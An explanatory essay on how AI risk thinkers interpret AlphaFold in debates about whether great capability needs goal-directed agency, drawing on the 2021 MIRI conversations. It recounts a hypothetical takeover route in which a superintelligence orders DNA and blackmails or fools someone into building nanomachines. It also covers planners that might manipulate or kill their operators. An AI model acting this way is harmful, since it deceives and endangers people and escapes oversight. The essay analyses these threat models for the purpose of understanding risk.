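# How AI risk thinkers interpret AlphaFold and similar results in the debate over agency and capability

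## What does AlphaFold do, and which claim about agency is it used to test?

AlphaFold, an artificial intelligence system developed by the London company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 beat every rival by a wide margin in a blind assessment in 2020, and the work won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

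Researchers who worry about AI risk most often worry about systems that pursue goals. A system more capable than people, with a goal its makers did not intend, would have reason to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. AlphaFold interested these researchers because it is very capable at its task but pursues no goal in the world. Some found this encouraging, since perhaps the AI systems that matter most can be like that too. Others answered that those systems will have to do a different kind of work. Much of this disagreement depends on what AlphaFold computes.

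### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply and have collected billions of sequences, but working out the shape, or structure, of a single protein can take months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of unique proteins with a known structure at around 100,000. Human proteins attract more effort than most, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of their residues (the individual amino acids in the chains).

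Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence alone had been an open problem for more than fifty years. Some researchers tried to simulate the physical forces between atoms, an approach that is appealing in theory but takes too much computation for proteins of even moderate size. Others used evolutionary evidence. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over generations, because a mutation in one is often harmful unless the other changes to compensate. Researchers can therefore compare the same protein's sequence across many species, look for pairs of positions that vary together, and guess that those positions are close together in the folded protein.

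Since 1994 researchers have tested such methods in a regular contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Entrants are given protein sequences and predict their structures, which experimenters have just worked out or are still working out, and have not made public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and that the methods still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

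### From sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 begins with a database search. Standard programs take the protein's amino-acid sequence, find related sequences from other organisms, and align them residue by residue in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If structures of a few related proteins are available, the system also uses them as templates.

The neural network then works on two tables. One is the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for each pair of residues, which comes to encode their relative position in space. A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the Evoformer, repeatedly revises both tables and passes information between them. The designers built some geometry into this process. Three residues form a triangle, and no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, so the entry for each pair is updated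 using the entries that link those two residues to a third.

A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid body that can move and rotate independently. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and repeated updates move them into place. The chain may break during these updates, which lets all regions of the protein settle at the same time. The result then goes back into the network as input for another pass, which the designers call recycling. The final output gives a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and an estimate of the prediction's accuracy at each residue. For a protein of 384 residues, this takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

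The network learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, using entries released up to 30 April 2018. The main training score measures how far each atom in the predicted structure lies from its true place when the two structures are aligned on the position and orientation of a given residue. Large errors are capped, and the comparison is repeated for the other residues. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce these distances. Jumper and colleagues also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, so that it learned evolutionary patterns no one had specified. Finally, they used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the real data. The main training run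 took about eleven days on 128 specialised processor cores, which is modest for a result of this importance.

At CASP14, held between May and July 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* cites the summed ranking on the contest's website, where AlphaFold scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1. AlphaFold was also accurate beyond the contest's 87 test items. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains that entered the archive of protein structures after the training cut-off and had no close relative in the training data.

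The system's accuracy dropped sharply when the alignment held fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it did badly on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different chains. AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), partly fixed the second problem. It predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. It replaces the old structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step. The diffusion model introduced a new error, because it could produce neat-looking structure in regions that have none, and the designers had to reduce this through training. On RNA, AlphaFold 3 still fell short of the best CASP15 entry that had help from human experts.

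The differences between the two versions don't matter to the argument about risk. Both can be called AlphaFold-style systems, meaning models that learn from many solved examples of one scientific problem, output answers to new instances of it, and take no actions.

### Where the optimisation happens

AlphaFold involves plenty of optimisation, in the sense of a search for whatever scores best on some measure. This happens during training, while the system computes each answer, and in the thinking of the people who built it and use it. Only those people choose actions for their effects on the world.

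Training searches for network parameters that produce predictions close to structures already in the Protein Data Bank. The score doesn't depend on what happens after a prediction is made. Jumper and colleagues describe the aim as producing the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That is a more modest aim than producing the structure that would be most useful to somebody, or even the one the protein has in a living cell.

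The way the network computes an answer can look more like deliberation. To see what the network was doing, the same researchers trained a separate read-out for each of its 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures over four passes. For an easy protein, the right shape appeared within the first few layers. For a hard one, a SARS-CoV-2 protein called ORF8, the network rearranged whole segments for many layers before it settled. The system also searches in two ways outside the network. It runs five trained models and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score, and a clean-up step adjusts the atoms to lower a physical energy function until no impossible bonds remain (which makes the structure tidier but no more accurate). In all these cases, the candidates are arrangements of atoms, and the score measures how well an arrangement describes the protein, regardless of how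 a biologist would react to it.

It is hard to see where AlphaFold's network would have gotten a plan or what the plan would be about. The network receives alignments and templates, and its training never rewarded it for the effects of its output. Nobody has worked out what all of its parameters do, however, so one cannot strictly rule out something resembling a plan among them.

People set the goals and act on AlphaFold's predictions. DeepMind's researchers picked the problem, defined the score and entered the contest because they wanted certain results. Experimenters use the predictions to interpret their own data, and drug designers may use them to choose which molecule to make. A system that includes these people does choose actions for their effects. Where to draw the system's boundary is disputed, and the question came up early in the debate.

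### The conversations of 2021

Most of the written arguments about what AlphaFold shows about agency come from a series of online chats in autumn 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on the dangers of advanced AI, hosted them on Discord. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was very pessimistic about how advanced AI would turn out, debated several less pessimistic people, starting with Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs were published. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. The introduction to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists later participants, including Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

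The first exchange matters most here. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked live on 5 and 8 September 2021, and they and Soares added written summaries and comments up to 12 September, with a few more in November. MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". It began publishing them in November 2021. Readers were publicly discussing the second conversation by 25 November, according to a later log between Shah and Yudkowsky. The last transcript appeared at the end of February 2022 (MIRI, *February 2022 newsletter*, 2022).

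The transcripts need careful reading because the participants are thinking aloud and often restate each other's views, sometimes to the other's annoyance. In a note at the start of the first transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point as his main idea because, he said, what he talks about depends on where the other person gets stuck. He added in a comment on 10 September that he had spent little time talking about consequentialism, the concept that dominates the transcript, until people started arguing with him about it.

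Consequentialism here means choosing outputs for their predicted outcomes, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. MIRI describes Yudkowsky's usage as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat. He said the whole animal is a small-scale consequentialist, because if the mouse is somewhere else, the cat moves differently and still catches it. The cat's visual cortex, which only works out what is in front of it, plausibly has "the epistemic nature rather than the planning nature". By this test, AlphaFold is more like the visual cortex than the whole cat.

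The term "agency" was Ngo's, and he admitted that it was underspecified. In his summary of 8 September, he took it to mean roughly "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes". This is a much stronger requirement than consequentialism. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves chooses each one for its consequences, but it has no large-scale motivations.

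Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where consequentialism lies. Ngo imagined an AI that only writes down good plans for reaching a given goal in a hypothetical situation. He suggested that such a system reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist, because it does not use its reasoning to get anything for itself. Yudkowsky replied that it would be somewhat safer, but that the danger lies in the planning, because the same system, given the real world as its hypothetical situation, would produce a plan that works in the real world, whoever carries it out. On his view, putting people between the machine and the world does not by itself make the machine safe. AlphaFold avoids this problem because it outputs atomic coordinates, which are not a plan that anyone could carry out.

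### A strong claim and a default claim

The claim that people test against AlphaFold comes in two versions, and a good deal of confusion arises from mixing them up.

It is hard to find anyone in the debate who holds the strong form of the claim, that every highly capable system must plan over outcomes. One clear counterexample would refute it, and AlphaFold looks like one if predicting protein structures counts as a high capability. Yudkowsky rejected the strong form on the first day, saying that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem by drawing on a huge stock of memorised proof patterns, and that a superhuman theorem-prover might well be easier to build without agency than with it. When Ngo summarised him as saying that something was impossible or inevitable, he repeatedly corrected the summary to say that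 it was so by default.

The default form of the claim is that the first machine learning systems that can do hard enough tasks will plan over outcomes, whether or not anyone meant them to. Yudkowsky's reasoning on 8 September was roughly that some problems are hard because they break up into a great many subproblems. He argued that training could find a separate solution to each, but will probably first find one set of general methods that fits them all, because that is easier to find. Such methods then also work on problems the system wasn't trained for. He compared this to teaching a machine to drive red cars. In principle, one could build a driver that is helpless in a blue car, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will also be able to drive blue ones.

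Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), stated the argument in similar terms. It holds that plans with a very large effect on the world require forecasting, spotting obstacles and looking for ways round them, and that people will build this kind of reasoning first because it is the simplest way to get such plans. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require such reasoning, but he doubted the sharp break and expected AI systems to progress gradually from shallow rules of thumb to less shallow ones.

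AlphaFold cannot refute the default form in the way it refutes the strong one, because the default form applies only to tasks that are "hard enough". Ngo pointed out that existing systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without any general ability to search for plans, and Yudkowsky agreed at once. What AlphaFold shows about the default form therefore depends on where the threshold lies, and on whether those who believe in it would have put protein structure prediction above or below it before they knew the result. If they may raise the threshold each time a system without agency passes it, no result of this kind could ever count against the claim, which would be a serious weakness. If the threshold was always well above protein folding, AlphaFold's success is roughly what the claim allows for.

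*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report published a few months earlier by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), separated three properties that are often conflated in talk of "advanced AI". Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough for the system to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe concerns only systems that have all three properties.

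In practice, a system can have agentic planning without strategic awareness. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and its successor MuZero are agentic planners on Carlsmith's definition, but AlphaGo models only the board and has no strategic awareness. AlphaFold has neither property. Even calling its capability advanced would be generous, because Carlsmith wants a system that could more or less fully automate a task like scientific research, and AlphaFold automates one step in one branch of it. People who cite AlphaFold as a case of capability without agency are using a looser standard of capability than Carlsmith's argument does, which limits what the example can show but doesn't make it worthless.

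Carlsmith himself listed classifying proteins among the tasks that do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, "at least at current levels of performance", and observed that inferring how an AI must do a task from how humans do it has a poor track record. He nevertheless gave three reasons why systems that plan might be developed anyway. They are useful, since so much of what people want done requires getting a particular result in a complicated world. They may also be the easiest systems to build, if the best way to automate many tasks with little data is to train one general agent and adapt it. And they may arise by accident, when training for something as innocent as text prediction favours internal planning because planning helps. Carlsmith gave the most weight to usefulness. AlphaFold bears only slightly on that reason, because it shows that one valuable task can be done without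 a system that plans, but not how many others can.

People have drawn three lessons from AlphaFold and similar results. The first is that great capability can come without dangerous agency. On 12 September, Soares guessed that Ngo saw progress "from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold" as evidence that such systems could be enough to save the world. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, dated 25 September, starts from Ngo's own observation that AIs far less general than people had expected had solved several of the field's grand challenges. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a growing collection of services is clearly similar. The second lesson is that AlphaFold is irrelevant to the tasks that decide the risk. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo on 8 September that designing molecular machines powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a world-destroying AI would pose problems different in kind from protein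 folding. The third is that AlphaFold is weak evidence about open-ended research, where somebody has to think up the hypotheses and experiments, because it started with a question biologists had posed half a century before and a large archive of answers. Yudkowsky had said that the need to come up with hypotheses and experiments makes science thornier than proving theorems, though he didn't mention AlphaFold.

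## Why was protein folding part of the AI risk debate before AlphaFold?

Protein folding entered the debate more than a decade before AlphaFold 2, as one step in a scenario for how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might gain physical power. Yudkowsky described the scenario in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in August 2006 and later published as a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Some readers doubted that even a superintelligence could complete the folding step. Yudkowsky and Soares both recalled those doubts after AlphaFold 2. People also cited AlphaFold as evidence in a separate argument about how suddenly AI improves.

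### The scenario of 2008

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a fast-thinking machine would be little threat because it could affect the world only as fast as human hands could work for it. He imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which he thought was physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He then asked readers to picture a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few microns per second. He thought its people would put all their creativity into getting faster arms.

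The faster arms he had in mind were engineered molecular machines that build things atom by atom or molecule by molecule, a technology called molecular nanotechnology. In 1992, Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for developing the idea, had analysed manipulators that would complete more than a million operations per second.

The chapter describes "one imaginable fast pathway" to molecular nanotechnology. The AI would first "crack the protein folding problem", well enough to write DNA strings whose proteins "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction". It would email the strings to commercial laboratories that make DNA to order, some of which already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. It would then pay, blackmail or fool somebody into mixing the delivered vials. The proteins would form a crude machine that works in liquid and follows outside instructions, perhaps patterns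 of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, much as a ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) follows instructions from genes. This machine would build a better one, and so on, until the AI had molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding.

He hedged the story heavily, warning that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find detailed stories more convincing. He called the pathway "strictly something I am thinking of", and a mind with the equivalent of 19,500 years to think during that week might well find a better one. An obstacle at one step would therefore have blocked the route he described without refuting his general claim.

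The folding step also requires more than predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold 2 does. Yudkowsky's AI has to find a sequence that will do a particular job, a task biologists call protein design. A good predictor helps because a designer can test candidate sequences on a computer before making any of them, but the designer still has to know what shape would do the job.

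### The NP-hardness objection

It was natural to doubt the folding step, because folding looked hard in principle as well as in practice. Around 1968, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out a paradox. A typical protein would need eons to try all its possible configurations, yet proteins fold in seconds (American Scientist, 1998).

Computer scientists stated the difficulty more formally. If a protein settles into its lowest-energy shape, then predicting that shape means finding the minimum, which is NP-hard in standard simplified models. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently. In the worst cases, the time required grows so quickly with the length of the chain that even enormous computers soon become useless. This made the objection stronger than an ordinary one about engineering, because a superintelligence would face the same mathematical limits as everyone else.

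In 2025, Soares, by then MIRI's president, described the objection and the reply to it on Jim Rutt's podcast, in *EP 327*. The reply, which he credited to "folks like Eliezer", was that nature doesn't solve NP-hard problems efficiently either. A folding chain can settle into any of several energy wells, not necessarily the deepest. In prion diseases, for example, a protein misfolds into a different stable shape, which can then spread to other copies of the protein. To know what a protein will do, an AI has to predict the shape the chain actually reaches. That may be much easier than finding the shape with the lowest possible energy.

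The reply is sound, but it only rebuts a supposed proof that prediction was impossible. It doesn't provide a method, and prediction could still have remained infeasible in practice.

An undated essay, *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, objects to a related argument, that folding must be tractable because evolution found so many proteins that fold. According to the essay, evolution's success shows only that one particular set of sequences folds easily. Evolution found that set by searching on a vast scale for billions of years and discarding whatever didn't work. Its success doesn't show how hard folding is in general, and the general problem is still NP-hard.

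That is correct, but the scenario doesn't require the AI to solve the general problem. A designer needs only enough proteins to build the machine, and can discard any sequence that folds unreliably or is too hard to predict. The essay leaves open how hard suitable proteins are to find, since newly invented proteins haven't gone through natural selection as natural ones have.

AlphaFold 2 exploits special features of natural proteins by learning from known structures and related sequences. The NP-hardness result still holds, because it concerns the worst case and doesn't assume those features. AlphaFold 2 has no method for finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain.

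### What Yudkowsky and Soares said afterwards

Yudkowsky brought up the old dispute on 8 September 2021, in his second live conversation with Ngo. They were discussing whether someone could build an AI that was good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered, "Perhaps, but not by default", and doubted that he could explain how he knew. In the transcript, he compared this to being asked how he could have known in 2008 that superintelligences would be able to crack protein folding on the way to nanotechnology, "which some people did question back in 2008".

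He immediately qualified the comparison, saying that the claim about folding had been "more of a slam-dunk" than the one he was now making. He also admitted that he could not have foreseen a system with "a prehuman level of general intelligence" managing folding as early as 2021, only a couple of years after OpenAI's early language model GPT-2.

This admission is partly about timing. It isn't a confession that he had expected only a general intelligence to solve folding. The 2008 chapter says that a superintelligence could solve it, which leaves open whether something much less capable could too.

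The comparison, however, gives his claim about nanosystems only modest support. In 2008 he was describing what a sufficiently intelligent system could do, while in 2021 he was describing what the first system able to do a certain task would probably be like. He could be right about the former and wrong about the latter. Protein folding fits the 2021 claim poorly, because the first system to predict structures well was specialised and had no understanding of people.

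Soares drew a stronger conclusion when he spoke to Rutt. He said that people who wanted to reject the scenario had picked protein folding as the least plausible of its many steps, one that even a superintelligence could not do. AlphaFold then did it. People now object to other steps, he said, but the original doubters must have found those objections weaker, or they would have raised them first. He concluded that "the strongest one has already fallen". He thinks the remaining steps are engineering of a kind that humans can already do, as they did when they designed moon rockets.

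Soares got AlphaFold's dates wrong, though the error doesn't affect his argument. He said he believed it had solved the problem in 2016, or maybe 2018, with newer versions later. DeepMind's first AlphaFold entered the CASP contest in 2018, but AlphaFold 2, in 2020, was the first version to make predictions accurate enough to rival many experiments. It therefore removed the obstacle about twelve years after the chapter came out.

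The assumption that doubters pick the hardest step is a bigger problem. People often attack the step they can say something definite about. Folding was a famous unsolved problem, and there was a theorem about it, whereas nobody could prove much about a liquid nanomachine controlled by sound, because the chapter hardly describes it. The nanomachine step may have attracted less criticism because it was vaguer, even if it was harder. Soares was also relying on memory, although Yudkowsky had also said that some people questioned the folding step. AlphaFold delivered only prediction, as Soares acknowledged when he said that the prediction part of the scenario was now available and that using it to develop new technology was a further task.

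Even so, AlphaFold is strong evidence against the specific doubt he described. If a specialised program can predict most protein structures, a superintelligence could too, if only by running that program. People who thought the NP-hardness result would stop any intelligence misjudged what it implied, and their mistake is a reason to be suspicious of similar arguments about other steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares still think nanotechnology of this kind is feasible, but they no longer rely much on the story. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues mainly from biology. Ribosomes already build a huge variety of molecular machines from instructions. Those machines can make things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood, so they might also make tools for building with stronger materials. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that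 early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build such things, even if they are physically possible. Their best guess is that these AIs could, because the task seems to require mostly thinking and shouldn't need very long experiments, but they say the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess. A critic of the 2008 scenario would now do better to dispute how much experimentation its later steps need than to dispute the protein folding step.

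Rutt saw that the example could also be used against Soares. If something far short of a superintelligence had solved folding, he suggested, perhaps something far short of one could also solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Soares replied that folding is a well-defined problem with many known answers to learn from, and that alignment has nothing comparable. That may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but Rutt was still right that solving folding did not take a superintelligence. The mind that solves folding in the 2008 story can also plan the rest of the route, deceive a helper and build the machines, while AlphaFold can do none of those things. The episode therefore supports Yudkowsky on what is physically feasible, but it also shows that at least one impressive step on his route needed no general intelligence.

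### Evidence about sudden progress

AlphaFold also had a use in the debate that had little to do with nanotechnology. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay in which Christiano argued that AI would transform the world fairly gradually. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects.

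The essay asked for historical examples of the opposite pattern, in which a key insight produces a sudden leap. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky offered several, including fission weapons, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. He described AlphaFold 2 as "shocking the heck out of everyone in the field of protein folding", even after the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. He attributed the result to DeepMind's unusual ability to combine many pieces, each of which probably had precedents elsewhere in AI.

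The contest results support his claim about the size of the jump, since no other entrant came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. His explanation fits less well with the idea of a single key insight, because a lab that combines many known pieces owes its advantage more to skill and organisation than to a secret.

Yudkowsky also used AlphaFold against the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the future of AI in late 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to progress smoothly and to need separate training in many specific domains, and would have expected somebody to have a system nearly as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it. Yudkowsky declared all three expectations refuted, but AlphaFold counts only against those about smooth progress and close rivals. If anything, it supports the view about separate training that he ascribed to Hanson, because DeepMind designed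 and trained it for one kind of problem. Yudkowsky's evidence for generality was GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks for which nobody had specifically trained it.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how sharply AlphaZero, DeepMind's later board-game program, broke with the trend. He said he expects progress to come more easily where people haven't yet spent much money, and that they will be spending vast sums on AI by the time it is transformative. The same reasoning might explain part of AlphaFold's lead, since a large company was competing mostly against academic groups. If so, a jump of that size would be less likely in a field where many rich companies were already competing.

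Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed what counts as an early, weaker version of a transformative AI. Yudkowsky asked whether systems that write simple computer games and solve protein folding would be enough to satisfy Christiano's prediction, after which an AI could improve itself explosively and build nanotechnology. Christiano said no, because he meant AI that makes people and machines together twice as good at further AI research, which predicting protein structures doesn't do. Earlier that evening, Yudkowsky had remarked that AlphaFold 2 had not yet had much impact on the real world. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

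## Does AlphaFold show that great capability can come without agency?

AlphaFold shows that great capability can come without agency on a single, well-defined scientific problem, and nobody in the 2021 conversations denied this. The participants disagreed about how far the example extends. Ngo argued that it might extend a long way, so that AIs could understand the world much better than people do, and do a great deal of science, before they could act in it well enough to be dangerous. He made most of this argument without mentioning AlphaFold.

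### Ngo's argument from training

On 5 September 2021, in the first transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. He cited GPT-3, which could do various reasoning tasks "while still not being very agentic". He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had needed to train language models to act in complex simulated environments before the models could reason.

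Humans are a difficult case for this view because they are both intelligent and inclined to seek power. Ngo attributed much of this to how they evolved. Human ancestors had to act constantly to survive, and their social lives rewarded gaining power over others. Evolution also had to pass information on through the genome, which is far too small to hold what one generation has learned. (In a later discussion of this with Alexander, Yudkowsky guessed that only about 7.5 megabytes of the genome specify how to wire a brain.) Each child therefore has to learn about the world afresh, which made individual humans better at unfamiliar tasks. Ngo thought this was one reason humans are more agentic than they would otherwise have been, and Yudkowsky called the point indisputable.

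Science, by contrast, had very little influence on how the human brain evolved. People do science with abilities that evolved for other purposes, whereas training a neural network on scientific problems adapts it to those problems. Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one that good at taking over the world.

In his summary of 8 September, Ngo thought AIs would probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power. In the meantime, people could use them, above all for alignment research. He made the same argument in 2022, when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (*First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). He said that humans have a comparative advantage at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, and are not very specialised for mathematics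 or for reasoning about alignment. AIs would eventually surpass people at all of these, but he hoped they would do so first at whatever is "most useful and least worrying".

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that an AI that can do science should be easier to build than one that can conquer the world. But he said Ngo would keep overestimating the gap until he learned what the two have in common. He also denied that humans want to take over the world only because it resembles things they evolved to do, and Ngo readily agreed. Yudkowsky replied that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

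Ngo had a fair answer to the charge of overestimating the gap. He said there is also an opposite bias, since people who don't know how different human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate parts of the brain behind them, and who would be much too ready to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. We can't tell from either bias how much science and power-seeking overlap.

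Ngo wrote up the case later that month, and Beth Barnes, another participant, questioned one of its analogies when she commented on a draft. Ngo had compared an AI trained only to answer questions with a chimpanzee. Chimps have reasonably general intelligence but can't easily apply it to science, because evolution never trained them to, and a question-answering AI might have the same trouble when it tried to influence the world. Barnes thought that predicting the world and influencing it plausibly have far more in common than chimp social life and science do. Her objection is a good one against an AI that answers questions about everything, including people and institutions, because someone who can predict how a person will respond to each of several messages needs little more to choose the most persuasive one. It is much weaker against a system that predicts only the positions of atoms.

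### Who cited AlphaFold as evidence?

Soares wrote the sentence that cites AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as evidence for this optimism. It was his guess at Ngo's view, which he labelled "my Richard-model". In this guess, Ngo hoped to save the world without highly coherent, laser-like plans. Soares then drafted a fuller version for Ngo to accept or correct, and said he suspected Ngo would not accept it in precisely that form.

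Ngo did not respond to the sentence in his next conversation with Yudkowsky. He spent much of that conversation arguing that Yudkowsky trusted the idea of consequentialism too much, just as he had once put too much weight on recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly makes itself smarter. Ngo came closest to a positive view when he said, in the second transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, that he could see many ways Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism. Near the end, Soares offered another guess, that much of Ngo's hope lay in a period of half-capable systems between today's shallow ones and the dangerous planners. Soares called this a shakier extrapolation, and Ngo did not comment on it either.

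Ngo himself brought up protein folding in the milder claim about grand challenges that opens his write-up of 25 September. He called the program that solved chess essentially useless for real-world tasks. He said the systems for Go, protein folding, and the video games StarCraft and Dota were nowhere near generalising to anything else, and he expected the trend to continue into many types of scientific research.

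This is a claim about generality, and most of his examples would be poor evidence about agency. A Go program, for instance, chooses moves in order to win. Yudkowsky later told Alexander that systems like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because searching ahead through possible moves is such a large part of how they work. He called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist" because it searches only for ways to win at Go. As far as he knew, GPT-2, an early language model, was much less consequentialist than a human. Soares's list of AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold therefore mixes different cases. AlphaGo shows that planning can be confined to one small domain, the GPT models show that a system can be fairly broad with little planning, and AlphaFold is the only one of the three that solved a famous scientific problem without planning anything.

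In the 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed "to a much greater extent" than readers of their debate might think, though he didn't mention AlphaFold or Soares's sentence about it. A general intelligence has to work out intermediate steps towards its goals, and alignment means asking it to do this everywhere except where humans are concerned. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was totally right that this exception becomes increasingly unnatural as a system gets better at working out such steps. He doubted only that this already holds for systems somewhat better than humans, and he compared reasoning from the limit of intelligence to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light.

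Ngo drew a lesson about generality from protein folding, and AlphaFold fits his argument about training, but there is no sign that he adopted the stronger sentence Soares wrote for him. He also admitted that his view of how pattern-memorisation gradually becomes general intelligence "loses points for being post-hoc", since his views had been closer to Yudkowsky's before the GPT models appeared.

Ngo was also talking about much broader systems than AlphaFold. In November 2021 Rohin Shah circulated a summary in which Ngo's hope rested on "narrow AI". Ngo asked him to change the term, in an email that appears in Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. He said he meant every system short of "literally world-destroying intelligence+agency", including general AIs that only answer questions. AlphaFold is among the tamest of these systems, so its safety is weak evidence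 about a general question-answerer, which would need a great deal of information about people to do its job.

### The visual cortex and the planner

Ngo's best example of capability without agency was the visual cortex. On 8 September he pointed out that it does quite impressive cognition, which he would call pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it is no coincidence that no whole animal is just a visual cortex.

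Yudkowsky also suggested a way to tell which parts of an animal are aimed at an outcome. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, many small parts of its brain adjust in ways that make it better at catching mice. To the extent that failure leaves the visual cortex unchanged, the visual cortex is not aimed at catching mice. This test is useful for AI systems because it requires knowing only what the training rewarded, not how to interpret the parameters. DeepMind adjusted AlphaFold's parameters according to how far its predicted atoms lay from known positions. No drug trial or biologist's reaction influenced those adjustments, so by this test AlphaFold is not aimed at affecting either one.

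Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, if the visual cortex can be non-consequentialist about which objects it recognises. Yudkowsky replied that this was asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a good plan is one that leads to a certain outcome, so anything that reliably picks good plans is selecting for outcomes, whatever goes on inside it.

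Ngo answered with the example of an AI that plans for hypothetical situations and only writes its plans down. He later summarized the idea as "consequentialism = problem-solving skills + using those skills to choose actions which achieve goals." This planner has only the problem-solving skills, whereas an AI that chooses what to say as a means to its own ends also uses them to achieve goals.

Yudkowsky objected that somebody could give the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation. He also argued that training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for reproductive success did not produce people who care only about reproductive success. He added that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its real readers.

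Soares predicted that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version.

Ngo then suggested that training might produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he denied that having an AI produce plans without executing them is a significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough to save the world. He said an AI whose plans were too weak for that would be "strategically isomorphic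 to a rock".

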